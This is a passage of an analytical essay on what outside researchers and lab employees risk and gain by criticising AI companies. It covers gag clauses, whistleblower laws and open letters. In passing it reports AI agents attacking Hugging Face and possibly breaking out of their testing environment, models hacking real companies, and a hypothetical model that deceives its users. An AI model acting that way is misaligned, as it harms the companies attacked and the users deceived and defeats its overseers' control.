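Companies also tend to justify a dismissal by citing a workplace rule. Google said that Mitchell had moved confidential files, and OpenAI said that the safety researchers it fired in October 2026 had broken its policies on sensitive information. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Whether or not these explanations are true, a company can't use them against a professor who has never had its files or worked with its staff.

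This makes the employee cases a poor guide to the risk for outsiders. Let w be the chance that a lab wants to punish a critic, and m the chance that it has an effective way to do so. The chance of a penalty is then

p = w × m.

Suppose that reading about Gebru and Kokotajlo raises a researcher's estimate of w from 10% to 40%. For a lab employee with an m of 90%, p rises from 9% to 36%. For a professor who tests only public chatbots and doesn't want a job at a lab, m might be 5%, so p rises from 0.5% to 2%. An independent tester who relies on free credits might have an m of 50%, so her p would rise from 5% to 20%. These percentages are guesses, but the professor and the tester could read the same news and reasonably decide differently.

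A lab may also be less bothered by criticism from outsiders than from employees. It can regard an employee's public criticism as disloyal, and readers tend to take that criticism more seriously because the employee has seen what goes on inside the lab.

But penalties against employees are much easier to notice, so most known cases would involve employees even if labs punished outsiders just as often.

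### Outsiders who become partly bound

Someone who works at a university or nonprofit can still give a lab some control over what she says. The lab would probably require a confidentiality agreement before a professor advised it for a few days, a doctoral student spent a summer there on a fellowship, or an evaluator tested its next model.

Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements restrict different things. Suppose a professor learns from an unpublished test that a model deceives its users. A confidentiality agreement could stop her from publishing the test, but she could still say that the company's public safety report was poor. A non-disparagement agreement could forbid even that criticism. It is usually much worse for an outside critic, because it restricts her from saying things that anyone else is free to say.

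Even an ordinary confidentiality agreement can complicate a researcher's later work. If the professor tests the public version of the chatbot and finds the same lies, the company's lawyers might suspect that she knew where to look, even though her new test uses nothing from the company. She may need notes showing that she found the problem independently, or she may decide that it's easier to study another company's model. Before she consulted for the lab, she could have published without these worries.

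OpenAI may have been enforcing confidentiality when it removed Labenz, an outsider, from its GPT-4 tests. There doesn't seem to be a publicly known case of a lab using a *non-disparagement* clause against a consultant, fellow or evaluator, but the public might not hear about one if the contract itself is secret.

Former employees are the outsiders most likely to have agreed to limits on how they can criticize a lab. A contract they signed on their first day may bind them for the rest of their careers, even if they move to a university or nonprofit.

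### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain discovered in October 2026 that their contracts barred them from criticizing Google for life. On October 21, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over the company's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could never criticize the company. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just quit over military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had raised the clause in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September and nothing had changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

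Staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted a "1984" emoji. Two current employees spoke anonymously to The Washington Post, which reviewed one of the contracts. The two employees wanted Google to remove the clause so that they could warn the public about the risks of AI. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported that one of them said people often find out about harms only when insiders speak up.

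The A.V. Club's *Google DeepMind researchers want out of NDA to discuss AI risks* called the disputed clause an NDA, the usual term for a confidentiality agreement, which makes the demand sound broader than it was. The clause was about criticism, and removing it wouldn't let anyone publish Google's secrets.

On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. A spokesperson said on November 3 that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and had recently stopped including the restriction on former employees in new contracts. Google didn't say whether it would change existing contracts, and even new employees can't disparage the company while they work there.

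A promise not to enforce a clause offers some protection, particularly once newspapers have printed it, but less than deleting the clause would. A former employee who wants to publish a harsh article in 2030 would have to trust a different executive to honor the promise this one made to staff in 2026. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it gives up very little by deleting it.

British law already limits the clause. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a legal breach, a danger to health and safety or certain other failures. But much ordinary criticism isn't a protected disclosure. An article arguing that Google should do less military work, for instance, might not reveal any such failure.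 And as one employee told the Post, a clause that Google can't enforce can still intimidate people.

The evidence that the clause intimidated staff is mostly testimony. Kirsch wrote that staff were scared to speak out about safety and military uses because of their contracts, according to *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026). Google replied that it had strict policies against retaliation. Liguori and Kirsch both ignored the clause, and there are no reports that Google has taken action against either of them.

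Some former DeepMind staff had already spoken out before the dispute. In September Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety there, wrote that AI had "the potential to kill us all" (Wu, 2026, *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*). He now works for BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety. His former colleague Josh Engels published a similar warning after moving to METR. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reported that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. But both men mainly warned about the whole industry, and under a non-disparagement clause that is safer than accusing Google of something specific.

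### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the AI law that Encode worked on, has protected lab employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law sets a high bar for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

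The proposed federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover far more people. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. They could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that a company had failed to deal with, even if the company hadn't broken any law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had warned the government, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that the agents might break out of their testing environment. It's unclear whether current law would have protected her from retaliation.

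The bill still wouldn't cover most outside researchers, because it applies only to an employer, which it defines as someone who pays the whistleblower for work.

| Who reports a grave danger to the government | SB 53 | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|
| A lab employee who works on critical safety risks | Protected | Protected |
| A lab employee with an unrelated job | Not protected | Protected |
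| An independent contractor whom the lab pays | Not protected | Protected |
| A METR employee who investigates the lab | Not protected | Probably not protected from the lab |
| A professor who tests the lab's public chatbot | Not protected | Not protected |

METR refuses money from AI companies to stay independent, so under the bill, a lab it investigates doesn't count as the employer of METR's staff. A consultant who took the lab's money would have more protection than METR's staff do. METR's lawyers could perhaps argue that free model access is a kind of payment, but the credits go to METR rather than to an individual, and METR provides its assessments mainly for the public.

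The bill also protects only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't protect statements to the press or the public, so it wouldn't have protected Gebru's paper or Kokotajlo's public criticism. If OpenAI had paid Labenz for his testing, it might have covered his conversation with the board member, but not his talks with outside experts.

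The office of Senator Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, complained that tech companies know much more about the dangers of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). Yet his bill would not protect an employee who took her concerns straight to an independent researcher. The researcher would have to rely on regulators or Congress to pass the information on.

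The law's remedies also suit employees best. Someone who won her case could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. If a lab fired an engineer who earned $550,000 a year and she was out of work for a year, the double back pay alone would be $1.1 million. An unpaid tester has no salary to double, so even if the law covered him, he would have to show that losing access had harmed him in some other way.

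None of this is law yet. In June 2026 the senators behind the bill offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and in late September Chuck Grassley, its main sponsor, tried to pass the bill without a full vote. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that the whistleblower bill was still pending. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Congress was also still negotiating the defense bill at the start of December.

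The European Union's whistleblower directive covers some people whom both American measures leave out, including volunteers, unpaid trainees and job applicants, if they learned about the wrongdoing through their work or application. A student who noticed something alarming during an interview at a lab could qualify, but one who found it by using a public chatbot would not.

The second student doesn't need a whistleblower law to publish her results, because she hasn't promised the lab secrecy. But the lab could still close her account, and a safe harbor like the one Longpre proposed would protect her from that better than any of these laws.

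## Who can afford to criticize, and what critics gain

Most outside researchers can't rely on a whistleblower law, so what they risk by criticizing a lab depends mainly on who pays them and what they want to do next. It also depends on what they might gain. The earlier rule set one possible loss against the critic's personal benefit, b. In practice she could lose several things, and the criticism might also bring her readers, a grant or a meeting with a senator. She speaks when

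b + rG > (1 − c)(p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …).

G is the value of such a reward to her, and r is her chance of getting it. For each possible loss, such as a missed job or a legal bill, p is the chance that it happens and L is its size, and c is the share of her losses that someone else would cover.

The doctoral student who feared that criticizing labs would cut her chance of a lab job by five percentage points expected to lose $55,000 by speaking out. She valued a clear conscience at $20,000, so she kept quiet. A 10% chance of a reward worth more than $350,000 would change her mind. So would a funder's promise to cover about two thirds of the loss, though it would be hard to insure anyone against not getting a job offer.

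### Four critics

Four people could publish the same criticism of the same lab and risk very different things.

| What she could lose | Tenured professor | Nonprofit employee | Doctoral student who wants a lab job | Writer paid by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job at a lab | Nothing, if she doesn't want one | Some | A lot | Little |
| Her current income | Little | A lot, if her employer or its funder objects | Some, if a company pays for her project | Some, if her readers disagree |
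| Friends and references | Some | A lot | A lot | Depends on her friends |
| Access to models | Some | A lot, if she works for an evaluator | Some | Little |
| Money for lawyers | Little | Some | Some | A lot |

The professor's largest cost is usually the salary she gave up by staying at a university. Heath (2026) reports that labs and other top payers now offer more than ten times what universities do, compared with two or three times a decade ago. She would have given up that money even if she had never criticized anyone, so it shouldn't affect her decision to speak.

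Tenure protects a professor's salary better than it protects her reputation. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift* links to a May 2026 essay in which the journalist Robert Wright accused the pro-AI lobby of smearing two professors, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, as stooges of China. Tegmark also runs a campaign group, so lobbyists had more reason to attack him than to attack most academics.

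Tenure doesn't protect her students either. If six of them hope to work at a lab, and she thinks an angry op-ed would lower each one's chance of an offer by one percentage point, the earlier estimates imply that together they would lose $66,000 on average. She might keep quiet for their sake.

A nonprofit employee also has to think about her coworkers, particularly if she works for an evaluator. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Nathan Labenz says auditors have told him for years that they must above all make sure a lab invites them back. One employee's harsh post could jeopardize that invitation for her whole office, so her manager might ask her to delete it even if he agreed with it. A group that campaigns against the labs might instead employ her to write such posts.

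Some people leave an institution so that they can speak freely. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse spent a year as a digital communications officer at the UK AI Security Institute and then became an independent writer. Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, says she left to speak her mind unfiltered. She gave up the job by choice, and her leaving doesn't show that the institute minded criticism of labs in particular. Someone who handles a government body's public statements would have to be careful about what she said on almost any subject.

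The doctoral student is the most exposed of the four, but she may also have the most to gain. She is unknown, so a careful audit that embarrasses a large company could establish her reputation, as it did for Raji when she was an undergraduate. A professor with 200 papers gains much less from one more. But the student would have to risk the job before finding out whether anybody noticed her audit.

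The writer's income depends on people who probably like her criticism. Say she has 1,500 subscribers who each pay $80 a year, or $120,000. A post attacking Anthropic that brings in 40 new subscribers and drives away ten is worth $2,400 a year. If she then writes that Anthropic handled an accident well, she may lose some of the new subscribers, so she too can censor herself, by holding back praise.

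A critic's income can also be precarious. At the end of July, Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, appealed for donations to keep Doom Debates, his show about the dangers of AI, going. OpenAI and Anthropic had just admitted that their models had hacked real companies, so even strong public interest in a subject may not guarantee a living to the people who cover it.

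### Nathan Lambert's choice

Nathan Lambert has been in two of these positions, working on open AI models at Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, while writing a newsletter called Interconnects. In June 2026 he described turning down higher pay so he could speak freely. He also described the hostility he had received and the people who silently agreed with him.

The pay he turned down is a cost he chose. The hostility may be a penalty, depending on what provoked it, though an angry reply does much less harm than a lost job. Silent agreement is harder to weigh. People who dislike a post can say so in public, while those who like it but fear for their jobs may only send the writer a private message, which makes him look more isolated in public than he is. But private agreement is also easy to give, and some of those people may just have been polite.

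Lambert has since left the institute, and his own explanation suggests an ordinary change of job. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he writes that after the release of the Olmo 3 model it was clear that changes were coming, and that he never got another big project of his usual kind started.

### Criticism as a career

Rob Wiblin argues that criticizing AI companies is now a job in its own right. He was responding to a month in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a scandal, in a podcast episode that 80,000 Hours (2026) posted on November 3. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he wants investigators to uncover misconduct, experts to explain it to journalists and politicians, campaign organizers to draw public attention to it, and more employees to object from inside the companies.

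A few small organizations already pay for such work. The Midas Project, the watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed, employs Leighton Woodhouse to make YouTube videos, as he explains in *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which OpenAI also subpoenaed, works with the attorney Tyler Whitmer.

Working as a critic of AI labs is unlikely to pay close to a lab salary. In the year before the subpoenas, The Midas Project's total income was under $75,000, less than a seventh of what a mid-level engineer could earn at Anthropic.

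More funding may become available to critics. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that the world urgently needs organizations to investigate AI accidents, check companies' safety claims and hold the companies accountable. According to the program's summary, many such projects could attract substantial philanthropic funding but lack people willing to build them. This should reassure a nonprofit researcher who thinks the field's largest funder objects to all criticism of labs, although she still can't infer how the funder would react to a particular attack on Anthropic.

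Wiblin calls the record of this work "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort that has gone into it." He says this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that their employees will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep staff.

One of the October scandals shows what criticism can achieve. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal law on AI. Under the draft, the government could stop a company from training a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single court in Washington. Any order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, get independent evaluations or report accidents.

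After the draft leaked, critics attacked it online. Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defense, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. The critics won a concession within weeks, when Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. As Wiblin reads the new position, states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but they still couldn't halt a model's training, which is the point he considers most important.

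Google's promise not to enforce its lifetime ban on criticism also came within days of public complaints, and OpenAI's 2024 reversal on vested equity was just as quick. But the companies gave up little in any of these cases, and OpenAI hasn't rehired the three safety researchers. Wiblin is also encouraging people to take up this career, so he is likely to emphasize what has worked.

If Wiblin is right about why criticism works, the most effective critics are the people lab employees trust. An employee who ignores a stranger calling her company evil may listen to an old friend who says it broke a promise, but the friend has more to lose by saying so.

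A critic who is paid a salary to criticize doesn't need a lab's goodwill, but she has to keep finding fault to justify her job, so readers may discount what she says. The forum post *AI and integrity* proposes a prize for people who give up lab money to speak honestly. It also suggests that foundations pay such a person for his account, especially if he is willing to forgo half of what he would have made. Giving up half would show readers that he was sincere. Full compensation would protect him better, but readers would see no sacrifice.

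### What well-known critics gained

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. By the fall of 2026, they were coming to him. He told Intelligencer that about six representatives came through a meeting planned with just one, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the account and credits the change to the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and the groundwork laid by the book.

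The groups that OpenAI subpoenaed have done reasonably well too:

- The Midas Project has grown beyond its founder, who was its only employee when the subpoenas arrived. Its investigations also reach people far from the AI safety community. A talk show host, Joy, in *Busted! MAGA Influencers Pay To Play Scam For NVIDIA/China Sales!*, promoted one that said more than 80 right-wing influencers had probably taken money to repeat the AI industry's talking points.
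- Encode saw SB 53, the California bill it had worked on, become law.
- Whitmer got almost two hours to discuss OpenAI's restructuring on 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025). The episode notes say the company had to agree to 20 serious requirements to get its plan past two state attorneys general.

It is hard to tell how much of this these groups owe to their criticism, and even harder to tell how much they owe to the subpoenas. Being a target probably made Johnston and Calvin better known, but interest in AI risk was growing anyway, and the attorneys general had their own reasons to examine the restructuring. The clearest conclusion is that the groups survived being subpoenaed by OpenAI.

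These people are also poor examples of what an ordinary critic can expect, because they became well known. If 100 researchers publish criticisms and only one is rewarded, with a $200,000 grant, the average reward is $2,000. Someone who knows only the winner's story will overestimate r, the chance of a reward, just as someone who has heard only about Gebru may overestimate the chance of a penalty.

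### Who is missing from the public debate

People who criticize labs in public are not a random sample of those who privately agree with them. Imagine that 1,000 people believe the same criticism, and that the safest are the most likely to publish it:

| | People who believe it | Chance of publishing | Public critics | Share of public critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professors | 100 | 40% | 40 | 33% |
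| Nonprofit employees | 300 | 10% | 30 | 25% |
| Doctoral students who want lab jobs | 550 | 2% | 11 | 9% |
| Writers paid by readers | 50 | 80% | 40 | 33% |

In this invented example, professors and writers make up 15% of those who believe the criticism but about two thirds of those who publish it. A newspaper reader could easily conclude that academics and bloggers hold this opinion and that young researchers who know the labs better don't share it. Each student who speaks represents 50 who agree with her, while each writer represents barely more than one.

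Multiplying the number of real critics this way would be rash, because a student who speaks up despite the risks may hold stronger views than her classmates or have a rich family. But the number of public critics is still weak evidence of how many people agree with them.

People who stay silent also withhold what they know. A professor or a blogger mostly works from public chatbots and published reports. An evaluator who has seen an unreleased model may know of a worse problem, but she depends more on the lab. Public criticism will therefore lean toward problems that outsiders can check.

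Public criticism of AI labs will probably be harsher than private opinion. Someone who admires a lab but thinks it made one serious mistake may keep quiet because she plans to apply for a job there. Critics who consider the lab unforgivable don't want to work there, so they lose nothing by offending it. The company can then complain, with some justification, that its public critics would never be satisfied.

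Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, published interviews with current and former lab employees about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz writes that such interviews tend to come from former employees. He says labs discourage current employees from giving them, mainly through cultural pressure but sometimes by not giving permission, especially at Anthropic.

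### Why it helps to sign together

People who would never publish a criticism alone may sign one with a thousand others. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a short letter warning that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

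The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). After more people signed, Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later fired, put the total at 1,386, including herself. She guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

A large number of names protects each signer if the company can't afford to punish them all. Say a lab would fire at most five people over a letter it hated, choosing them at random, and that each would lose two years' pay, or $1.1 million. With N signers, each person's expected loss is

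5 × $1,100,000 / N.

This comes to $550,000 each for ten signers and less than $5,000 each for 1,134. An employee who would pay $20,000 for a clear conscience would find it worth signing once there are more than 275 names.

But nobody wants to be among the first 275. Organizers can get around this by keeping the names secret until they have enough, and publishing nothing if they fall short. It also helps if people know how many of their colleagues agree. Employees of Google and OpenAI made this point in a letter urging limits on military AI. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

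Being part of a large group protects organizers much less, because a company that wants to make an example of somebody can single them out. After OpenAI fired Wang, Korbak and Balesni, a commenter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* said they had been central to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the Hugging Face investigation and the effort to keep models' reasoning readable. Of the three, the letter is the least likely reason for the firings, since OpenAI had endorsed it.

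Outside researchers can protect themselves the same way by signing together. A lab can easily reject one student who accused it of misreporting a test, but it would find it harder to reject all 200 people who repeated the test and signed the result. Professors could sign first because they have less to lose.

### A letter the companies liked

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" shows how quickly lab employees will sign such a letter, but it is almost no evidence of how their employers treat criticism they dislike. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it within a day. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Even a lab that fired everyone who embarrassed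 it would let its staff sign a letter it supported.

The letter was also easy for a company to like. Its signers asked Washington to act on the whole industry and didn't accuse any lab of breaking a promise. They acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone without falling behind, which gives every lab an excuse not to.

Earlier letters were less comfortable for the labs. In 2024, the 13 people behind "A Right to Warn", some of whom hid their names, asked for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The later letter drew more than 1,300 signers partly because alarm about AI had grown for two years, but probably also because some signers' chief executives were on the list.

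The military letter is a better test than "Pacing the Frontier" because OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that worried the signers. Hundreds of people still signed it, though its main target was the government. Willison (2026) describes another possible test, a letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic didn't sign it and published its own position three days later, so it would be mildly reassuring if an Anthropic employee had signed and later been promoted.

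If Wang's guess is right, about nine in ten lab employees didn't sign "Pacing the Frontier." Their bosses supported the letter, so they can hardly all have been afraid to sign it. Many must have disagreed, been busy or not seen the point, and the same would be true of many people who don't sign a letter that their bosses hate.

The letter probably helps outside researchers mainly by making them more respectable. Axios observed that a cause once led by AI skeptics, academics and local opponents of data centers now had the support of labs' co-founders and chief scientists. A doctoral student who says AI development may need to slow down can point out that Amodei agrees, though he is much less likely to help her if she says Anthropic misreported a test.
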